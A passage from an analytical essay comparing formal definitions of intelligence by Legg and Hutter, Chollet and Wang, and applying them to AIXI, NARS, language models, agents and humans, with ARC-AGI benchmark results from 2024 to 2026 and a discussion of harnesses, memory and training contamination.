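- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI.

After 100,000 cycles, MC-AIXI ranked first and Random last. All the agents scored lower in shorter runs, but only MC-AIXI changed position relative to the others, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it did more planning. Each agent was tested on 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computation to test on that many.

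The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols, lengthened the observations or swapped the order of observation and reward. They concluded that the test behaved sensibly, but still called its dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem. In their favour, BF was the first and only language they tried. But their variations were all minor changes to BF, far smaller than the differences between machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs, and every agent except Random was a general learner. A fairer test of this dependence would include a specialist agent and a reference machine that favours its speciality.

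### The same tasks for people and Q-learning

The ANYNT project in Spain aimed to test people, animals and machines on one scale. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) tested a prototype on 20 people and a Q-learning program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and lecturers in a university department, aged 20 to 50.

Each task consisted of a set of connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells in a repeating pattern, and the player gained reward by being in the same cell as Good and lost it by being in the same cell as Evil. Each person did seven tasks, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each, for a total of 350 moves, and Q-learning did the same tasks. The people saw coloured cells and symbols and had to work out what produced the rewards, while Q-learning received a compact description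 of each cell's contents. Insa Cabrera also tuned Q-learning's two settings in advance by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each.

On a scale from −1 to 1, where random moves earn 0 on average, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). With so few participants, the results are compatible with a true lead of up to about 0.09 for Q-learning or 0.05 for people. Both scored lower on more complex patterns, but the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

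In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said they had not understood how the tasks worked until about halfway through. Many found the patterns hard to memorise and the colours distracting. But the short tasks did not obviously favour the program, because Q-learning usually needs many moves to learn.

In the thesis, Insa Cabrera concluded that people and machines can take the same test, but that this test did not place them correctly on a common scale, since Q-learning is not very intelligent. Insa Cabrera attributed much of this to the preference for simple environments, because randomly generated simple patterns rarely let people reuse what they learned in an earlier task or cooperate with others. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the tasks had a simple random structure that suited algorithms better than people.

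A defender of universal intelligence could reply that people are mediocre across the full range of computable environments. Legg and Hutter raised that possibility themselves, because much of the human brain specialises in signals from the human senses. The reply is consistent, but accepting it makes the definition less similar to the ordinary concept of intelligence, and such similarity is one of Carnap's requirements. The experiment is too small and too far from the full measure to make this reply necessary. Its seven short tasks came from one narrow family of environments, and it estimated complexity by the length of the pattern after ordinary file compression.

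### Language models as the reference machine

The closest recent application to language models tests prediction instead of action. It builds on the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998. Test-takers supply the missing letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. The test measures difficulty with Levin's complexity, Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike K, is computable.

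Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is then a description in English, and its complexity is higher when the model assigns its words a lower probability. The phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a low-complexity program for generating Italy, Slovenia, Croatia and so on. A minimal machine with no knowledge of geography would need a much longer program. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, had already suggested measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia, and a language model supplies that kind of knowledge.

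An item's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to do so. Hernández-Orallo generated 151 sequences and removed those with unreliable answers, those with a rival rule of similar complexity that predicts a different continuation, and those the reference model could not continue correctly with a hint. With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the reference, 51 items remained. Twelve language models then had three attempts at each item to get the next five terms right. Their success fell steadily as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch's Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, ability measured on these items had a correlation of 0.76 with the index.

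The results still depend on the choice of reference model. The smaller Qwen3-8B could certify only 32 items and assigned many of them higher difficulties than Qwen3-14B did. Two small open-weight models ranked last with all three reference models that Hernández-Orallo tried, but the order of the others changed. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated success rate fell to one third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 97 and 125, which reverses their order. Part of the change may be because the reference models certified different items. The broad agreement supports Legg and Hutter's hope that sensible reference machines give similar results, but it does not extend to models that score close together.

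This test is also narrower than universal intelligence. The sequences do not respond to the model's actions, so it never has to explore or give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Legg and Hutter criticised the original C-test for the same reason, writing that success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo proposes interactive tasks, such as small games, as a next step.

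### Verdicts on the comparison systems

| System | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | Low if it stores conversation, near the maximum if it stores AIXI's actions |
| ELIZA | Very low |
| Chess engine | Very low |
| AIXI | The maximum, on its own reference machine |
| NARS | Unknown, depends on how well it learns from reward |
| Frozen language model | No verdict until someone supplies a reward, then depends on the set-up |
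| Language-model agent | Unknown, probably higher than the model alone |
| Adult human | Unknown, similar to Q-learning in the ANYNT tasks |

Block's table contains only conversation, so it would fail in most other environments. But Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table of AIXI's actions over enough early cycles can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Legg and Hutter do not mind whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

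ELIZA and the chess engine do not learn from reward. In the AIQ test, such a system must average zero, because it acts the same way when the rewards are reversed, so its gains in one version cancel its losses in the other. Under the original definition, it would still collect some reward by luck. *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue below a very simple learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, since that learner can exploit regularities in many environments.

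The measure does not penalize AIXI for using unlimited computation, which is Wang's main objection to it. NARS could be measured this way if someone translated rewards into goals it can pursue. Its score would then depend on how much it could learn from those rewards in the most heavily weighted environments. Its lack of initial skills would matter less in environments that leave time to learn.

The frozen language model is the hardest system to score. It qualifies as an agent once a tester writes the observations, rewards and actions as text. But a model trained only to continue text has not been trained to seek the rewards. If it is given the record of an agent that keeps losing, it may well predict more losing moves. The tester can instruct it to maximise reward, but the score then measures the model and the instruction together. A different instruction could change the score, just as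 a persona changed the results of the imitation game.

Another option is to reward the model for correct predictions. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents a proof that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction on which AIXI is based. That would be a reason to expect high scores in environments that only require predictions, but it would be little evidence about scores in environments where the agent has to act to find out what earns reward.

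*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, which describes only agents that maximise an external reward, to agents with other goals. It expresses these goals as a utility function that rates possible histories. This helps when a system's goals are known, but for a text predictor the tester would still have to choose the utility function, and that choice could make the score high or low.

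The language-model agent avoids part of this difficulty because the surrounding program can state the goal, pass each reward back to the model and keep a record of what worked. The agent can then use the result of an action many cycles later, even when the original exchange no longer fits in the model's input. Its score would still depend on the instructions and the memory system, so the score would measure the whole agent rather than the model alone.

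## Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks demanded beyond that experience. Unlike universal intelligence, this definition takes into account where a system's abilities come from.

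### Skill and intelligence

Skill is how well a system performs a task. Chollet objects to using it as a measure of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that would also help them learn other things. A chess engine's strength isn't evidence of such an ability, because the programmers did the learning. People have long complained that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something that was supposed to require it. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. Wang draws a similar distinction between a system's ability and the rate at which that ability changes.

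Chollet offers this as a useful working definition for research and does not claim that it is the only valid one. The definition is openly centred on humans. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale, but Chollet holds that intelligence can only be measured relative to a range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

### The formula

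In Chollet's set-up, an intelligent system learns a task and produces a "skill program" that performs it. During training, the current program responds to a series of situations, and the system uses the feedback to write a better program. The final program then responds to new situations without the system's help. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games would be an intelligent system in this sense, and a trained network would be one of its skill programs.

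The system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in the chosen range, of

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E), summed over every C that brings the system to skill θ.

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on solving it. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability, so a system that learns the task from only half of its likely curricula gets part of the credit. The other three terms, generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E), are ratios of program lengths, based on Kolmogorov complexity.

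Priors are the share of a task's shortest solution that the system already contains before training. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long, but a programmer who could copy freely from the untrained system would need to add only 70 bits. The system's priors are 0.3. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to this figure, so a system that contains an encyclopaedia is not penalised on a game that doesn't need one.

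Experience is the relevant information in training that the system does not yet have. If a fast learner absorbs 40 useful bits the first time it sees them, its experience is 0.4, and repeating them adds nothing. For a slow learner, the same 40 bits count again each time it sees them, until it has absorbed them.

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the solution differs from the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. In Chollet's example, points on a line are labelled true or false, and the training points are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The shortest rule that fits them labels positive numbers true. If the next point, −0.1, is also true, that rule fails, while a longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. When the shortest program that fits the training data also works on the new situations,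 the difficulty is zero, and so is the system's score for the task.

In the formula's version of this term, the programmer can also copy from the untrained system. If the solution then needs 20 more bits, the difficulty is 0.2, and the fast learner's ratio is 0.2/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.29. A slow learner that had to see the 40 bits three times would get 0.2/(0.3 + 1.2), or about 0.13. Prior knowledge therefore lowers a score in two ways, by raising the priors and by reducing the difficulty, so a system that could do the task from the start scores close to zero.

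A simplified example shows how far this measure can depart from a ranking by skill. It leaves out the values and the generalisation difficulty, and counts priors and experience in arbitrary units. A system that reaches 80% with priors of 5 and experience of 10 scores 0.8/15 = 0.053. Another that reaches 95% with the same priors but experience of 1,000 scores 0.95/1,005 = 0.0009. The first system is therefore about 56 times as intelligent by this measure, although the second performs better.

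That result depends on comparing the systems at different levels of skill. Chollet recommends a fixed threshold that both can reach. If the threshold were 90%, the first system would never reach it and would score zero, so the ranking would reverse. If it were 80%, the second system's experience would count only until it reached 80%, and that amount might be far less than 1,000.

Nobody can calculate the full formula for a real system. It has the same problems as Kolmogorov complexity, including dependence on a reference machine. For a language model, calculating it would also require working out how much of the information in the weights is relevant to each task. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors to see which needs less experience to reach the same level of skill.

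### Three tests of one definition

Chollet published the definition together with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red object until it touches a blue one. The test-taker must then draw the output for a new input, with every cell correct. The puzzles assume only Core Knowledge, psychologists' term for the basic ideas of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people may be born with. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

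These design rules substitute for the terms of the formula. The small number of examples limits experience within a puzzle, the restriction to Core Knowledge is meant to equalise priors, and a new rule for every puzzle forces the test-taker to generalise. But the score is the share of puzzles solved, without dividing by priors or experience. A system that has trained on a million similar puzzles therefore gets the same score as one that has seen none, if both solve the same share.

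ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format and leaves out the same terms. Its puzzles combine several rules or steps and take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) also lists the goal of making the puzzles harder for programs to solve by brute-force search.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to find out by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For each level the agent completes, its score is

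(human actions / agent actions)²

where the human figure comes from a somewhat better than typical member of the public who finished the level. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25%. Beating the human earns only a little extra, and ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human median. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

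The score therefore includes experience within the game, unlike in the earlier tests, but it measures this only by actions that affect the game. It does not count reasoning, tool calls or anything the system learned before the game began. The designers considered generalisation difficulty only when checking their own games. They treated two games as too similar if a single program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

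### One model, three results

The three ARC-AGI tests are all meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 95% on ARC-AGI-1 and 85% on ARC-AGI-2. It scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a result ARC Prize confirmed in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC-AGI-3 run cost about $10,000, according to The Decoder.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An agent that finished every level of every game using three times as many actions as the human baseline would score 11%. An agent that finished only the first level of each five-level game, using four times the baseline, would score about 0.42%. So GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% doesn't mean that it learned nothing, and the score isn't on the same scale as 85% of puzzles solved.

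ARC Prize still found real failures when it examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models often identified what an action did but not what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus finished the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept using that theory in the second level, and never recovered. A puzzle that supplies examples cannot expose this kind of mistake, because the test-taker does not have to decide what to try next.

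Scores also depend on how tasks are selected. *ARC-AGI-2* gives "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a design guideline, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim of the whole series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people. Each new version therefore concentrates on what current AI systems do badly, which partly explains low scores at launch. ARC Prize also selected games by human results, keeping a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it, so the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not describe the average player.

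### How the scores rose in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under conditions that were the same for every company, and 99.9% when run with a different program around it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December figures for the newest models.

| Model | Date | Standard program | Provider's settings |
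|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in what information the model retains between moves. With ARC Prize's standard program, it keeps only the notes it writes. With the provider's settings, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the program condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI pointed this out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings enabled.

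Memory can matter more than additional thinking. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off but the provider's settings on. That is 34 points above its best result with the standard program. Constantin also corrects a comparison that spread widely at the time, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the 7.8% came from the standard program, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

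Cost doesn't follow the usual pattern either, since the higher scores cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% score cost $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting, while a medium setting cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%. More reasoning before each move led to fewer moves, and so to fewer calls to the model. The 99.9% score cost less than either, at $18,817. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists these costs beside the scores, but the scores don't take cost into account.

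Letting the surrounding program help has been contentious. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* excluded such programs from the official ranking because their designers can build in their own understanding of the games. With one specially designed program, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% in another game. According to The Decoder, Chollet has since said that general settings any customer can use are acceptable, but programs made for the benchmark are not. He admits that different settings make it harder to compare companies fairly, but accepts this if the companies report their settings and costs.

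This boundary is sensible for comparing a machine with a person. Human players keep their train of thought from one move to the next, which the standard program prevents a model from doing. The standard figures are still safer for ranking models against each other. They put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, a difference that a perfect score obtained with additional memory would not show.

### Learning, training or search

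High scores have raised the same suspicion since OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Progress had been slow until then. OpenAI's models had gone from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and the best result on the private puzzles that year was 55.5% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance that showed an ability, not seen before in OpenAI's GPT models, to adapt to new tasks (quoted in Willison, 2024).

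A critic of that reading can say that o3 combined practice with an expensive search, and that neither is what Chollet meant by intelligence. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) shows that o3 also produced six samples per puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the other.

The complaint about practice is only a weak objection to the test, because Chollet's original rules gave every test-taker the training puzzles, partly so that machines could learn Core Knowledge from them, and each private puzzle has its own rule. Under the formula, though, whatever o3 gained from the training puzzles would count as priors and lower its score. A person who solved the same private puzzles without practice would get more credit.

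The complaint about search is weaker under the 2019 definition as written, because its formula counts information and ignores computation. A thousand attempts that bring no new information do not lower the system's score. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions. ARC Prize has moved in that direction, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources. Critics who fault o3 for its computing costs are applying this later, stricter idea. Under the 2019 formula, o3 showed some intelligence, but the test could not establish how much because it did not measure the information o3 started with.

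Training became a bigger problem after o3. Developers can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that the data had reached at least one leading model. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC-AGI colour for each number in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The model therefore knew the format, which breaks Chollet's rule that nobody should be able to practise for the test in advance. This doesn't show how many of its correct answers depended on that knowledge.

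Some much smaller systems come closer to what the formula is meant to reward. ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving and solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the benchmark's own puzzles. Both systems score far below GPT-5.5 but, as in the simplified case above, may be more intelligent in Chollet's sense if the range of tasks is limited to coloured grids. Over the wider range of tasks that people care about, they would score almost nothing because they cannot learn most of those tasks.

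A system trained on little data can still have large priors. AlexNot, a program without neural networks, solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* explains that pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide AlexNot's search. Anything in those pattern-matchers that helps with the puzzles belongs in the denominator of the efficiency ratio, just as a language model's training does.

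Interactive games were meant to make practice and search less useful, but an early trial version of ARC-AGI-3 only partly achieved this. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing in advance and explores each game systematically, keeping a map of the states it has visited. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels and did much better than agents based on leading language models. The final version penalizes this kind of exploration by squaring the ratio of actions. Its designers also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leeway for the opening levels.

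The results from late 2026 are therefore better evidence of learning than o3's were. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Brute force cannot explain that result, since every wasted move lowers the score. ARC Prize also observed the model writing down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them.

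Preparation is harder to exclude, because training on thousands of invented games could teach a model how to approach games of this kind even if it had never seen the private ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3. The entry learned during play by testing guesses with short runs of actions and recording the confirmed rules in files, without training any weights on the test games. But one of the selected versions used weights that had already been trained by reinforcement learning for this kind of work. Such a system learns each game quickly partly because it has practiced learning other games.

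The formula's result depends on whether that practice made the system a better learner or gave it part of the answer. Chollet would not count general learning strategies among the priors to control for, because they are the intelligence being measured, but he admits that the line between strategies and knowledge is partly subjective. Two researchers who agree on every fact about a model's training could still disagree about whether it gave the model strategies or knowledge.

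### Verdicts on the comparison systems

The verdicts below follow from applying Chollet's formula to each system, with ARC-AGI results where they help.

| System | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | None |
| ELIZA | None |
| Chess engine | None, despite its skill |
| AIXI | No strict verdict, but a close approximation would probably score high |
| NARS | Unknown, helped by its small priors wherever it reaches the required skill |
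| Frozen language model | Some, but the amount depends on how its training counts |
| Language-model agent | Higher than the model alone, and above the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 if training is ignored |
| Adult human | High, and the reference for the tests |

The lookup table contains its whole solution from the start, so the generalisation difficulty is zero, however well it converses. The same is true of a table of AIXI's actions, which ranks near the top under the universal intelligence measure. ELIZA and the chess engine are skill programs in Chollet's terms, and whatever intelligence went into them came from their programmers.

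Chollet treats intelligent systems as programs, and no program can carry out AIXI's calculation. A close approximation would start with little knowledge of any particular task and learn as much as possible from each observation, and Chollet's formula would ignore the enormous amount of computation this required. The approximation might still do badly on ARC-AGI-1. Without built-in ideas about objects and space, it may need more than three examples to find the rule, so the test could rank it below a person even if the formula did not.

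NARS has small priors, but it gets no credit for a task it cannot learn to the required level. Under the basic formula, a system is also reset before each new task, which removes the main advantage of one that never stops learning. Chollet notes that researchers could extend the formula to lifelong learning.

For the frozen language model, the result depends on whether the training algorithm or the model itself is being judged. The algorithm used an enormous amount of experience to produce the model. If the model is being judged, only what it learns from the prompt counts as learning, and its training counts as priors to the extent that the training is relevant. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Letting the same kind of model reason at length before answering raised scores greatly, with no change to its weights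 during the test.

The language-model agent can add to what it knows as it plays, but this ability depends heavily on the surrounding program, as the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% shows.

Adult humans do well partly because Chollet chose tasks that matter to people and puzzles that suit their innate knowledge. He does not treat human efficiency as an upper limit. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is also demanding for individuals, since a player who takes 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline scores only 44% on that level.

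## Adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources

Chollet's formula does not account for how much computation a learner uses. Pei Wang makes a shortage of computation part of his definition of intelligence, which is a system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it already knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory the procedure takes. For example, a sorting program has both, but a person choosing a career has neither and must still decide.

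### Finite, real-time and open to any task

Wang breaks this insufficiency down into three conditions. One is that the system must be finite, meaning that its speed and memory stay roughly constant and that it manages them itself. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of a computer with a full disk. When a new file doesn't fit, the user decides how to make space, so the computer has limited storage but does not manage it itself.

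The system must also work in real time. New tasks can arrive while it is busy with others, and an answer loses value the later it comes. An ordinary algorithm that takes three seconds to run has no answer to give after two seconds, and its answer is no better if the user waits seven. A person asked the same question could give a rough answer early and improve it if time allowed.

The third condition is openness. The system must accept any task or information in a form it can read, including tasks beyond its present skills and statements that contradict its beliefs.

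Limited resources alone do not satisfy these conditions. A pocket calculator has limited resources, but they are enough for every sum it accepts. Wang makes this point about the economist Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which describes how agents with limited time and information make sensible decisions. A system can satisfy Simon's theory by taking on only the tasks it can handle, which Wang's third condition rules out. Wang argues that a system can solve a problem and still meet the conditions, because the shortage exists when the system starts the task and the conditions describe its overall situation, not every task.

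Wang counts an adjustment as adaptive if the system's past experience supports it, whether or not it helps. In the earlier coin game, suppose someone swaps in fair coins after the counting program has learned to guess two heads. The program then does worse than one that always guesses one head. Its switch to guessing two heads was still adaptive, because nothing in its experience suggested that the coins would be swapped. Wang judges adjustments this way because a system open to an unrestricted future has no guarantee that the future will resemble the past. The counting program is not intelligent by his definition, though, since it accepts only one kind of task.

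Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however great. Wang calls this instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed procedure is often the better choice because it is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. Nothing works in a completely unpredictable environment, so intelligence has the advantage where things change, but not too fast.

### Ability and its rate of change

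Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving score at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that score is changing. He calls the first skill and considers the second closer to intelligence. He distinguishes four curves, which he and his co-authors had introduced in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018):

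- In computation, S never changes, so S′ is zero.
- In machine learning, S rises during training and then levels off, so S′ falls towards zero.
- In adaptation, S keeps rising at a roughly constant rate. Wang places NARS here.
- In superintelligence, S and S′ both keep growing. Wang includes this curve only as a conceptual possibility and does not consider it realistic.

Suppose four systems follow these curves, with t in months, and a tester examines them in month 6.

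| Curve | S(t) | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | S′ in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Machine learning | 90 − 80 × 2^(−t/2) | 10 | 80 | 89 | 3.5 |
| Adaptation | 20 + 10t | 20 | 80 | 140 | 10 |
| Superintelligence | 10 × 2^(t/2) | 10 | 80 | 640 | 28 |

All four score 80, so the score doesn't show the rate. Knowing a system's age doesn't help either unless the tester also knows its starting score. Human intelligence tests avoid this problem because people start with similar innate abilities, so a high score at a given age usually means fast learning. Wang points out that IQ was originally a ratio of mental age to actual age. A computer, however, can start with any score its programmers can build in.

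The example also shows that rankings by S′ depend on when the systems are tested. The machine-learning system gains 70 points in the first six months, while the adaptive system gains only 60, and for nearly three months the machine-learning system is also learning faster. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* ranks the four types by learning in the order of the table, but that order only holds once training has begun to level off. A tester would therefore have to keep measuring. The rate also depends on what the system had to learn from, since a system left idle for a month gains nothing. Chollet avoids this second problem by dividing by experience instead of time. Wang sees an overlap between their definitions, but thinks the original ARC puzzles rely too much on vision to be a suitable test of NARS.

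### AIXI and the dispute over resources

Legg and Hutter knew Wang's definition when they published theirs, and called adding resource limits "superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they argue, the definition does not need to mention them. If they are not, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people would not consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

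The first half of this argument fails because most computers, though finite, have enough resources for the tasks they accept. Wang's condition therefore excludes calculators and sorting programs, while a condition that only required finite resources would include them. The comparison between the rat and the human is also irrelevant, because Wang does not divide ability by brain size and both would be working with too little knowledge and time.

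The imaginary computer is a harder case for Wang. He replies that all the intelligence tests he knows of have an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people do not usually call it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. A time limit shows that testers care about speed, but not that someone with unlimited time would have no intelligence. The point about exhaustive search is persuasive for a program that tries every line of play in a game and learns nothing. But AIXI starts without knowing which world it is in and learns from what it observes, so it fails Wang's definition only because it never runs short of computation. Denying it any intelligence for that reason alone is far from ordinary usage, which counts against the definition under Carnap's requirement of similarity.

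Wang's better argument is against treating AIXI as an ideal that real systems can approximate, as its defenders do. *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that a system with limited resources does not necessarily converge on the unlimited one as it gets more of them. AIXI never has to decide what to forget, which task to drop or when to stop computing, so it gives a builder no guidance on those decisions. This is a strong reason not to use AIXI as a model for real systems, but a much weaker reason to call it unintelligent.

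Wang also objects that AIXI's actions can change only its rewards and never its environment, but this goes too far. Although the rule that generates the environment's responses stays the same in Legg and Hutter's formal version, those responses can depend on everything the agent has done, so an agent could lock itself out of a room for good.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts adaptation as part of intelligence, and the opposite verdicts on AIXI depend only on whether the definition also includes limited resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the two definitions together and considers adaptation to the environment among the ideas closest to a consensus. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, also treats adaptation as indispensable but, like Wang, includes limited resources in the definition.

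### Learning within a conversation

A frozen language model easily meets the openness condition because it accepts any text, including requests beyond its skills and statements that contradict its training. It does less well on the other two conditions. When a conversation exceeds the model's input limit, the user or the surrounding software decides what to cut, as with the full disk. The model also finishes one reply before it takes up the next message, and does not divide its time among competing tasks.

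Whether the model adapts depends on the period measured. Suppose a user teaches it an invented card game, and its win rate rises from 40% to 60% over 50 hands. Within that conversation S′ is positive, and the improvement comes from experience. In the next conversation the model starts again at 40%, so S′ is zero across conversations. This matches Wang's description of computation as a process that returns to the same initial state after each run.

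Some recent writers would not count this as adaptation by the model. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) classifies large language models as mostly narrow because a human adapts them to each task, and argues that calling this adaptation "prompting" instead of "training" makes no difference. In TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that a true general intelligence would learn constantly, with or without a user, whereas GPT-5 Pro stopped learning when OpenAI released it.

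The argument about prompting applies when a user rewords the instructions until the answer comes out well, but not when a model reads an error message, corrects its program and tries again, because then no person is doing the adapting. This can still count as adaptation even if the whole conversation is one fixed calculation from the text so far to the next reply, since Wang accepts that NARS also runs on algorithms. He argues that NARS has no fixed procedure for each type of problem because its internal state never returns to an earlier point. The same is true of a conversation until someone starts a new one. Learning within a conversation is therefore adaptation in Wang's sense, but the system that adapts lasts only as long as the conversation, so Goertzel's objection about the lack of permanence still stands.

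Benchmarks have begun to measure this kind of learning. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tracks a model's answers to questions about a story whose facts change as it goes on. If the true answer changes, a model that updates correctly shows "adaptability", one that switches to a wrong answer shows "maladaptation", and one that keeps its outdated answer shows "stubbornness". If the true answer stays the same, switching to a wrong one is "volatility". Under Wang's definition, a wrong update can still be adaptive if the story so far supported it, so a benchmark scored against the truth may undercount adaptation in his sense.

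A language-model agent with stored memory avoids the reset, because it can save what it learned about the card game and start the next session at 60%. If the agent itself also decides what to keep and what to delete, it manages a finite memory as Wang requires. It works in real time if the surrounding program lets new tasks interrupt old ones. Its learning curve may still level off like that of machine learning, because everything it learns has to fit into notes that it can later find and use. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes another approach, NARS-GPT, which combines a GPT-style model with NARS so that it can retain knowledge and update its long-term memory.

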